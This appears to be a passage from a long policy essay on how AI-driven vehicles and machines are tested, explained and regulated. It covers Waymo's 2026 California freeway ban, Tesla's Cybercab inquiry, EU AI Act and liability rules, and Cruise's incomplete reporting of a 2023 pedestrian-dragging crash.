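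Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same formula requires less than 4 million miles for a claim about injuries. Waymo has driven more than enough miles for that, but its mileage is marginal for a claim about deaths and far too low for a claim about how the cars behave in even rarer events, such as earthquakes.

The calculation also assumes that the machine stays the same. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule as those in the trials, but Waymo's miles were driven by many versions of its software. After a major update, only the miles driven since then test the new version directly. Ten million miles without a death would rule out only death rates above 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

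Waymo does not have to start over after each update, since it can replay recorded scenes in simulation, and older miles remain relevant to whatever the update did not change. But engineers have to know what that is. In ordinary code, they can often find out by comparing the old and new versions. Retraining a neural network can change all of its weights at once, so they need either new tests or some understanding of what the network does.

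A good average safety record also doesn't show why a particular injury happened. If Waymo's cars have 18 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 100, the people in those 18 may still want to know what caused them.

### Closed lanes in California

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways despite the company's record. The trouble had begun in the spring, when Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo stopped using freeways in May. In June it filed a recall report that, according to Potter, described more than a dozen such cases. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, which were to avoid freeways until they received a software update, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After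 Recall*. Waymo resumed freeway driving later in the year.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles concluded that Waymo's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it restricted freeway driving in its other markets too.

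Both the DMV and Waymo could be right. A car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anybody slightly improves the company's crash rate, because it adds miles but no crash. The 82% figure also comes mostly from city streets, because Waymo began carrying the public on freeways only in November 2025. And the formula for deaths treats failures as independent, but three cars entered the same closure. Unlike most human drivers' mistakes, a flaw in shared software can affect every car that meets the same situation.

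ABC News reports that for the ban to be lifted, Waymo must provide enough evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department as saying that the company must also demonstrate "effective corrective" action. These conditions concern what the cars can do and whether the repair works. In its public statements, the department does not ask for the reasons behind a neural network's output, so in principle Waymo could meet the conditions with tests alone.

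In practice, the failed repair makes tests alone harder to accept. According to KQED, the DMV stressed that the new incidents came after corrective actions for similar ones in May. Several faults could make a car enter a closed lane, and each would need a different repair:

| Possible fault | Repair | Test of the repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cameras or lidar did not pick out the cones | Better sensing or more training images | Cones at various distances, in rain and at night |
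| The software detected the cones but did not conclude that the lane was closed | Training or rules for different layouts of cones and signs | Layouts that the engineers did not use in training |
| The software knew about the closure but chose that route anyway | A change to how it weighs a closure against blocking traffic | Closures where stopping or turning off is awkward |

If the engineers repaired the first fault when the real one was the second, the cars would pass the first test and still enter closed lanes. The best practical argument for explanation is that a repair based on a wrong diagnosis can still produce a convincing test result. But the November incidents don't prove that Waymo misdiagnosed anything. The engineers may have found the right cause and repaired it incompletely, or the cars may have met a new kind of closure. Engineers can also improve a network by retraining it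 on many more closures, without learning which internal features were at fault. They would then need a wide range of tests, because they couldn't predict which closures would still cause trouble.

Waymo announced two more recalls on 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). They cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. One recall still had no remedy by the end of November.

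### An argument with evidence attached

California requires more than test mileage. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles with a safety driver, and another 50,000 without one, before a company can apply to deploy them commercially. Kalra and Paddock put the US injury rate at 77 per 100 million miles, or about 0.04 per 50,000 miles, so a fairly bad driver would probably complete the test without injuring anyone.

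The rules therefore also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies must report system failures and hard braking, which can reveal a problem before it causes a crash. The department can also limit where a company's cars drive, as it did with Waymo.

A safety case starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until each one has evidence. Suppose the forklift's maker claims that the detector finds people in time in any well-lit warehouse. The maker stages 3,000 crossings in its own test hall, and the detector misses none. By the 3/n rule, the maker can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.1%, but only for crossings like those. The hall has yellow floor markings, so the result may not hold in a customer's warehouse without them.

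An explanation can serve as evidence here. The maker could erase the markings from the test images and run the detector again. If the scores hardly change, the maker has a reason to expect similar results on an unmarked floor. If they drop sharply, the detector was relying on the markings, and the 3,000 successes are much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. The driver never needs to see this explanation, but it does have to be faithful, because a false one would make the safety case more persuasive without making the truck safer.

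In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) examined a real case, their model for advising when to take patients off a ventilator. They used explanation methods to check what the model's advice depended on, and showed where the results would fit in a safety argument. They concluded that such methods are valuable but cannot establish safety by themselves. That seems right, since a system that detects people could rely on the right features and still respond too late.

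Safety cases have a weakness too, because the people who write them usually want to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because most of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway after some 30 years of successful flying, and so were careless in looking for causes of failure. A company with 270 million miles behind it could make the same mistake, which is a reason to have somebody outside the company try to refute its safety case.

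### What the vehicle standards ask for

Engineers who build AI into road vehicles can use several standards, which deal with different parts of the problem:

| Standard | Main subject |
| --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Dangers from faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Dangers that arise although nothing is broken, because the design is not good enough for the situation |
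| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI components, including their safety requirements, training data, testing and monitoring in use |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Design, verification and validation of automated driving systems |
| UL 4600 (first edition 2020) | Safety cases for autonomous products |

A detector's failure to see a person in poor light usually falls under ISO 21448, because the lens, the chip and the code may all be working as designed. Engineers applying the standard look for "triggering conditions", which are circumstances that turn a design limitation into a danger, such as dim light combined with a half-hidden person. They then reduce the risk from known conditions and search for unknown ones.

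This amounts to requiring an explanation of how the whole vehicle behaves in its surroundings. An engineer must be able to say, for example, that the car misses people who are half hidden in dim light, but need not identify which network weights cause this. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI component in more detail and calls for a reasoned argument that it is safe enough, supported by evidence about the data as well as test results. None of the five standards requires a manufacturer to explain every decision of a neural network.

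That compromise is sensible as long as the engineers find the important conditions. They can find "dim light" by thinking about cameras. They are less likely to guess that a detector depends on floor markings, but studying the network itself may reveal conditions like this that nobody would have thought to test.

### Two kinds of explainability in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats explanations for engineers and explanations for crews as separate problems. Its *Concept Paper: Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them as a team. In November 2025 the agency built on this work by proposing more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

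Development and post-operational explainability is for the people who design, certify, maintain and investigate a system. EASA places it under AI assurance, alongside the requirements for training data, testing and recording. Operational explainability is for end users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, and comes under human factors. The applicant must work out which outputs need an explanation, how much detail suits the user and the task, and when the explanation should appear.

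A network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing may be responding to a road that runs beside most of the runways in its training data, rather than to the runway itself. Its developers would want to check for this, as would an investigator after an accident. The pilots, who have perhaps a minute before touchdown, need to know whether the system's position estimate is reliable at that moment and what to use if it isn't.

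The two kinds of explanation also need different tests. The developers' explanation has to be faithful, while the pilots' explanation has to lead to better decisions, which a company can check only with pilots in a simulator. A faithful explanation could still fail the simulator test, because people given fuller explanations sometimes accept more bad advice.

EASA also accepts that it may be impossible to explain a system well enough, and calls for other safeguards against the remaining risk. For the runway system, these might include an independent position from satellite navigation, or a monitor that switches the network off in fog. So a lack of explanation does not automatically rule a system out, but the applicant has to compensate with safeguards that people can understand and test.

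### What Tesla has to justify

In the United States, manufacturers can sell a car without prior approval of its design. They certify that it meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began offering rides in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a self-certified driverless taxi with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), into "the process and technical data" behind the certification, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

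A week later, the agency ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully, according to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*. The agency asked which standards Tesla thinks do not apply to a car without a driver. It also asked about the standard for brakes, which requires a foot control to activate them. The Cybercab has no brake pedal. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reports that Tesla answered by the extended deadline of 30 October but marked the whole reply confidential, so outsiders cannot judge its reasoning.

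Tesla may have a defensible argument, because a rule that specifies a foot control assumes a human driver, and NHTSA is revising several of these standards, including those for brake pedals and mirrors. But Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) notes that the existing rules stay in force until that work is complete. Amazon's driverless taxi company, Zoox, instead petitioned NHTSA and received approval in July, according to Stan's *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (2026).

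Here Tesla has to justify a claim about the vehicle, using the text of the standards, design documents and test results. It could do so without explaining its neural network or knowing why the software brakes for one shadow and not another. Even a complete account of every weight in the network would not show that a car without a pedal satisfies a rule about pedals.

NHTSA has a separate file on how the same car drives. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition, supported by links to three videos, which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast past schools. In October the agency began evaluating whether to grant it. If the allegation is true, answering it properly would involve two further questions:

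| Question about the Cybercab | Evidence that could answer it |
| --- | --- |
| Does it meet every safety standard that applies? | The standards, the design and the certification tests |
| How often does it speed in school zones? | Recorded speeds from many trips past many schools |
| Why did it speed on a particular trip? | The car's log, its map and experiments with the software |

Three videos cannot establish how often the car speeds in school zones, and even an exact rate would not show whether it had missed the sign, had the wrong school hours on its map or had followed the surrounding traffic. Tesla could correct a map the same day. If the software had learned to keep up with the car in front, the repair would take longer, and the car might also speed in places where no one has filmed it.

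## What does the law require to be explained, and to whom?

If the forklift had struck the colleague behind the boxes, three European laws would largely determine who could demand an explanation. The AI Act sets duties for AI systems that could cause serious harm, the Machinery Regulation covers the forklift as a machine, and the Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation from manufacturers. In July 2026 the EU changed how the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation interact, and forklifts are among the products most affected.

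### Logs, instructions and supervisors

The heaviest duties in the AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. If AI software helps to keep a regional electricity grid stable, for example, the software company is the provider and the grid operator is the deployer. This year's amendments did not change the wording of the articles on records, information and human oversight, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

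Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The log must help people identify risks and monitor the system after its sale. For systems that recognise people at a distance, the Act lists what the log must contain, including the start and end of each use and the input that led to a match. For a grid or a lift, the Act has no such list and requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". A provider could argue that a log of commands is enough, while an investigator would also want the sensor readings behind them.

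Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. An authority can demand the provider's logs if it gives reasons. An injured person has no such power under these articles.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state its expected accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce it. For example, if the provider knows that poor light makes a detector less accurate, the instructions must mention it. They must also describe any technical means of explaining the output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such function can still comply if deployers can interpret the output in some other way.

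Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it runs. Supervisors must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. The deployer must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

A regulator could read "effectively" as requiring proof that supervisors catch failures, and the experiments with drone operators give reason to doubt that they do. But the article doesn't specify a test, so a provider might offer a training course and a stop button instead of that proof.

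### Which physical systems the Act reaches

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product that contains it. Annex III lists the uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure. Annex I lists EU product laws. If one of these laws requires an outside body to assess a product, AI that is the product or serves as a safety component of it is high-risk.

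Articles 12 to 14 apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, but not Section B. For Section B products, similar requirements have to come through the law for each sector.

| System | Where the Act lists it | Articles 12 to 14 | Right to an explanation (Article 86) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety software for an electricity grid or for traffic control | Annex III, point 2 | From 2 December 2027 | No |
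| Software that decides which emergency calls get an ambulance first | Annex III, point 5 | From 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Software that rates forklift drivers from their trucks' data | Annex III, point 4 | From 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| High-risk AI in a lift or an insulin pump | Annex I, Section A | From 2 August 2028 | No |
| The forklift's person detector | Annex I, Section B | Only through machinery law | No |
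| AI that drives a car or a train | Annex I, Section B | Only through vehicle or rail law | No |

Article 86 contains the Act's only individual right to an explanation, and it hardly applies to physical systems. It covers a person affected by a decision that a deployer based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer would not normally have to explain the model's internal features.

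The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, except those in point 2, critical infrastructure. If a grid operator follows its software's advice and cuts power to a district, the article gives a resident who depends on an electric ventilator no right to ask why, although national electricity law might. A patient whose ambulance came late because software ranked the call as less urgent could ask for an explanation under Article 86.

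In the warehouse, the right would protect the driver better than the person in the truck's path. If the employer disciplined the driver because software had rated a near miss as careless driving, the driver could demand an explanation of that decision. A colleague injured by the truck could not demand an explanation of the brake's behaviour, because machinery is outside Annex III and it would be odd to call a missed detection a decision by the warehouse.

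The 2026 amendment postpones until December 2027 the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk, but Article 86 still applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The right to an explanation therefore seems to exist already, although the rules that define which systems it covers do not yet apply. A claim before December 2027 would probably fail, or at least begin with a dispute over which systems count as high-risk.

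### Why machinery moved

The later dates come from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which has been in force since 27 July 2026. It moved the date for Annex III uses back 16 months from August 2026, and the date for AI in products back a year from August 2027. The legislators' reason was that technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules.

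The same regulation moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B because the AI Act and machinery law overlapped. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives examples including anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect humans, which closely resemble the forklift's system. Before the move, the manufacturer might have needed one assessment of the detector under the AI Act and another of the whole truck under machinery law. Machinery law is now meant to cover both.

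The European Commission must therefore add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it writes under powers given by the legislators. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and ensure protection consistent with the AI Act. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer can use those written for the AI Act to show that it meets the corresponding requirements.

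Ståhl and Romani, speaking for the trade unions, call the result a two-year limbo. They attribute the change to lobbying by parts of the machinery industry and say that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work. They are right about the last point, since the Omnibus lists provisions that let companies combine their AI risk and quality procedures with those required by product law. The unions also object that a standard can show a manufacturer how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one.

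Their complaint about timing is a less convincing objection to the move itself. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the AI Act's duties would still not have applied to forklifts until 2 August 2028, because the Omnibus postponed them for all such products. The move does add a risk that the replacement rules will be late or weak. The Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act, and if the Commission misses its deadline, the AI Act's duties will not apply in the meantime.

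The Commission must carry over the AI Act's design requirements, including Articles 12 to 14, and its rules on quality management, providers' logs, monitoring and incident reports. The list omits Article 26 on deployers, which requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at the workplace, and to keep the logs they control. This omission could matter to workers, although general workplace safety law still obliges employers to inform them about risks. That law doesn't specifically require employers to keep a detector's log.

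### What the forklift's maker owes now

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, already contains some rules on explanations and records. Ståhl and Romani therefore go too far on explanation when they say that the regulation, as it stands, has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, though their claim seems fair for data quality and bias.

| When the maker puts the truck on the market | What the rules require |
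| --- | --- |
| Before 20 January 2027 | The older Machinery Directive, with general safety duties and warnings |
| From 20 January 2027 | Warnings about remaining risks, records of software versions and, for some learning systems, records of safety decisions and communication of planned actions |
| From 2 August 2028 at the latest | The same, plus AI requirements that the Commission still has to write |

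The duty to warn applies to every machine. If the manufacturer cannot remove a risk, it must tell users about the shortcomings of its protective measures. If those measures are known to work less well in dim aisles, for example, the manufacturer would have to state this in the instructions.

A more ambitious provision applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. Where relevant, such a machine should communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". "Operators" includes people who install, clean, maintain and repair the machine. The rule therefore leaves out bystanders but covers maintenance engineers, for whom IEEE 7001 has no separate group.

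This duty is unusually close to a right to an explanation, but it would not have helped in the aisle because the truck had no plan to brake. It is better suited to cases such as a robot arm about to swing left.

For the same kind of machine, the control system must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year, twice the AI Act's minimum. Records of software versions must be kept for five years, which would help an engineer find the model that was running on the day in question. Both sets of records exist "exclusively" to show an authority that the machine meets the safety requirements, and a safety representative cannot use these provisions to obtain them.

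It is also unclear whether the forklift's detector counts as self-evolving. It learned from data, but the supplier may have fixed its weights before the sale, so it no longer learns. If "self-evolving" means that a machine keeps changing in use, the manufacturer could avoid the duties to record decisions and communicate plans until the new rules arrive. That would be strange, because a fixed network can be just as hard to understand as one that is still learning.

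The Omnibus definition of "safety component" excludes systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A brake meant to stop the truck from hitting people easily meets that test, so the unions' fear that a narrower definition might exclude automatic braking looks less urgent.

### When nobody can prove the defect

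The injured colleague can instead seek an explanation through a claim for compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, including software. The claimant must prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

Suppose the warehouse buys a new truck in February 2027, and on 1 March it hits the colleague. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, the court must take into account any failure to do so. This helps the colleague, because an emergency brake has no other purpose, but the court must also consider all the other circumstances, including what the instructions said about dim aisles.

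The colleague can ask the court to order disclosure. Once the colleague has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require a party to present evidence in an easily understandable way if the cost is reasonable. A manufacturer that disclosed ten million lines of detection scores might therefore have to explain them.

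If the evidence is still not enough, several presumptions can help:

| What happened in the forklift case | What the court presumes |
| --- | --- |
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence | The truck was defective |
| The truck broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The truck was defective |
| The truck obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The truck was defective |
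| The truck was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last row matters most for neural networks. The colleague needs to show that a defect is likely, but doesn't need to know which features lowered the detector's score. An expert could place a dummy behind boxes in the same light and drive the same model of truck towards it 20 times. If the truck failed to brake in 14 of those runs, the colleague would have a good argument that a defect is likely. The directive does not define "likely", so courts may set different thresholds.

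The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, but it may need its own explanation to do so. It might show that a forklift mast had blocked the camera, or that the colleague had taped over the lens. This is harder for a company that does not understand its own detector, so the law gives it a financial reason to investigate without requiring it to use an interpretable model.

Opacity could also help the company. The directive excuses a manufacturer who proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was in its control. A manufacturer might argue this about a detector that had learned, unnoticed, to rely on floor markings. The argument should fail if a simple test on an unmarked floor would have exposed the problem, because the defence depends on what could have been discovered, not what the company knew.

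When several companies are involved, the law also does not require the injured person to prove which part was to blame. In the earlier example, the truck braked late although the detector and the tracker both worked as specified. The colleague can sue the truck's maker for the product as a whole. The detector's supplier can defend itself by showing that the defect came from the truck's design. The manufacturer owes the colleague the same amount even if the employer left a lamp broken, but may owe less if the colleague was careless.

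The data on the truck's decisions may be gone before the colleague's time to sue runs out. The colleague normally has three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible, which in this case means until at least 1 March 2030. The Machinery Regulation requires the data to be kept only until 1 March 2028. After that, the manufacturer may lawfully have nothing to disclose, and a court would probably not penalise it for that. The manufacturer might also argue that claimants cannot obtain records kept "exclusively" for authorities, and the two laws do not clearly say whether they can.

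Delay in the public rules can also weaken private claims, because a claimant can rely on the breach of a mandatory safety rule only if that rule exists. Until the Commission's requirements for AI in machinery apply, the colleague will have fewer such rules to rely on.

### Twenty-seven versions of the directive

The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a recent correction changed this cutoff date. Trucks already on the market by then stay under the old rules, even if they injure someone years later.

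Some member states will probably miss the deadline. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that about a third had published draft bills. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) found in the same month that many states were not progressing, and that meaningful differences between the national versions were already appearing.

Under long-standing rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, a person cannot usually rely on an untransposed directive against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may be unable to read into it a duty of disclosure or a presumption that it does not contain. A worker hit by a truck in a country that has not transposed the directive could therefore be worse off than one hit by the same model in a country that has.

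Northern Ireland, though outside the EU, must also implement the directive by the same date, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The rest of the United Kingdom does not have to, so the evidence available after an accident in Belfast may differ from that available in Liverpool.

### Driverless cars in America and Britain

The AI Act does not apply directly to AI in cars, and the United States has no comparable federal act. American law relies more on reports after something has gone wrong. A standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021 and revised in 2025 requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was active at the time or in the 30 seconds before. They must report serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, within five days. The form records facts such as the place, the speed and the injuries, and includes a narrative,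 but companies do not have to explain on it why the software chose its path.

A recall comes closer to an explanation. When a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it has five working days to notify NHTSA, and its report must describe the defect, the risk and the cause. The agency publishes these reports, and owners receive a letter in plain language. But a manufacturer can give the cause as "the software did not respond to a closed lane" without saying whether the car failed to detect the cones or misclassified them. And where the manufacturer owns the fleet, as Waymo does, the owner's letter goes to the company, not to passengers.

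California requires more in advance, including a safety case before commercial use under its new rules. Its Vehicle Code also requires a driverless car to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the manufacturer to keep the data for three years. People in California generally have two years to sue over an injury, so the data should still be available when they sue. Under the EU's machinery rules, the required retention period ends before the deadline to sue. American claimants can also use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. Discovery is usually broader than what European courts allow.

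Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 tries to spare victims from having to explain why an automated car failed. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the injured person and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. An injured cyclist, for example, would not need to prove that the software was defective. The insurer would have a strong interest in finding out whether it was, and far more money than the cyclist to spend on experts.

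The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds public duties. Each authorised vehicle must have a company that takes responsibility for how it drives. That company commits a crime if it gives the government false safety information or withholds relevant information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is badly hurt as a result. The Act also provides for inspectors who, much like the NTSB, investigate incidents to prevent future harm rather than to assign blame. In 2025 the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so much of this has yet to be tested.

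Neither country gives a pedestrian a personal right to ask a company why its car behaved as it did. The British scheme may still serve an injured person best, since compensation doesn't depend on understanding the software. But a quick payment can end the victim's involvement before anyone has found the cause, and the public must then rely on inspectors and regulators to keep looking.

### An insulin pump in the United States

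The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk medical devices before they go on sale, and issues non-binding guidance on what it would like to see. In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. The principles recommend telling users about a device's purpose, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. A pump could therefore follow the principles even if nobody can explain how its network sets doses.

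In January 2025 the FDA published more detailed draft guidance. It recommends that labelling state that the device uses AI and describe its input data, output, performance in tests and known limitations. These recommendations are similar to Article 13 of the AI Act, but that article will legally bind European manufacturers from August 2028, unless the Commission decides that medical device law already offers equivalent protection.

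US law rewards explainability in one case. Since 2016, it has exempted some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals from sensors, so it excludes an insulin pump, which has to read a glucose sensor. This distinction makes sense because a doctor has time to check the reasons for a recommended prescription, but a sleeping patient cannot review a dose before the pump delivers it.

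The duties are firmer after someone is harmed. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The agency publishes many of these reports with personal details and trade secrets removed. The patient can read the published reports, but they describe what happened to the device and the person, often before anyone knows the cause.

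### Who is owed what

| Person or body | Before harm | After harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisation using the system | EU: instructions with accuracy, known weaknesses and ways to interpret the output | EU: the logs it controls, which it must keep for at least six months if the AI Act applies directly |
| Operator or supervisor | EU: the means to understand, override and stop a high-risk system. For some learning machines, its planned actions and reasons | No special right to the machine's log |
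| Workers and their representatives | EU: notice of high-risk AI at work, but not under this rule for AI in machinery | No special right to the machine's log |
| Person affected by a decision in a listed use | EU: notice that the deployer is using high-risk AI | EU: an explanation from the deployer, except for critical infrastructure |
| Bystander | No individual right to an explanation in the EU, US or UK rules described here | The rights of an injured person, if hurt |
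| Injured person | The same general warnings as other users, if they use the product | EU: evidence through a court and possible presumptions of defect. US: discovery in a lawsuit. Britain: payment from a self-driving car's insurer |
| Patient or clinician | US: recommended labelling on purpose, performance and limits | US: public reports of deaths and serious injuries |
| Regulator | EU: technical documents on request. California: a safety case. FDA: evidence for devices that it reviews | EU: logs and reports of serious incidents. US: reports of crashes, defects and injuries |
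| Accident investigator | Usually nothing | US and Britain: legal powers to obtain evidence, with the British powers for automated vehicles still being introduced |

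## What happens when public accountability conflicts with companies' interests?

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman at a crossing and drove away. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph.

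An insurer deciding who should pay would mainly want to know who caused the first collision. The answer favored Cruise, because the other driver caused it and the taxi could hardly have avoided the pedestrian. But a regulator deciding whether Cruise's other taxis should stay on the road would care more that the taxi then dragged her 20 feet, because any of the others might do the same. Over the next few weeks, Cruise told officials much more about the collision than about the dragging.

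### What Cruise told whom

Several regulators were entitled to the facts. At the time, NHTSA required a written report within one day, covering events before, during and after a crash. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) both issued permits for driverless taxis. The first row below comes from the investigation that Cruise commissioned. The other rows come from NHTSA's *Consent Order* with the company, CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023), and the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

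| Date | Recipient | What Cruise provided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–3 October | Journalists | A statement and an early video without the dragging, which Cruise did not correct once it knew more |
| 3 October | NHTSA, by video call | A spoken summary without the dragging, and a video that failed to play at that point |
| 3 October | CPUC, by telephone | An account in which the taxi stopped at once and contacted remote assistance |
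| 3 October | NHTSA, in writing | The full video, and a report that left out the dragging |
| 11 October | NHTSA, in writing | A second report that left out the dragging |
| 19 October | CPUC | The full video |
| 3 November | NHTSA, in writing | The first report to describe the dragging |

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out how this had happened, and the firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. According to the findings Cruise published, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings on 3 October. Staff planned to play the full 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", expecting officials to ask questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably stopped officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (Insurance Journal,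 2024) reports that, according to two people who knew the recording, the dragging was easy to miss even when the video played in full.

NHTSA therefore already had the evidence when it received a report that left out the most important part. Even when a company hands over everything it recorded, its summary can mislead people who rely on it.

The omission also affected people who had never dealt with Cruise's staff. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, pointed out in a filing in the case that the city relies on the commission to collect information about driverless passenger services.

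CPUC noted that under its rules, a company can mislead it by omitting essential facts, whether or not anyone intended to, so its lawyers did not have to prove that Cruise had lied. This rule is useful because intent is hard to establish. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise had chosen and paid, concluded that the evidence to date did not show that Cruise's staff had set out to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The firm's conclusion and Cruise's admission may be compatible, because the firm focused mainly on the briefings and the charge concerned a written report.

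The commission fined Cruise $112,500, the maximum available, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days without a full account (Claims Journal, 2024). NHTSA's $1.5 million penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine brought the total to about $2.1 million, which is little for a company backed by General Motors. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. The DMV suspended them on 24 October 2023, Cruise then stopped driving nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors gave up on the taxi service.

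### Four reasons for withholding information

Cruise published Quinn Emanuel's report in full, but it published an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent with confidential business information removed. The readable findings still showed that the taxi's software had mistaken the impact for a collision with its side, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error also kept it from recognising that it was already in the outermost lane.

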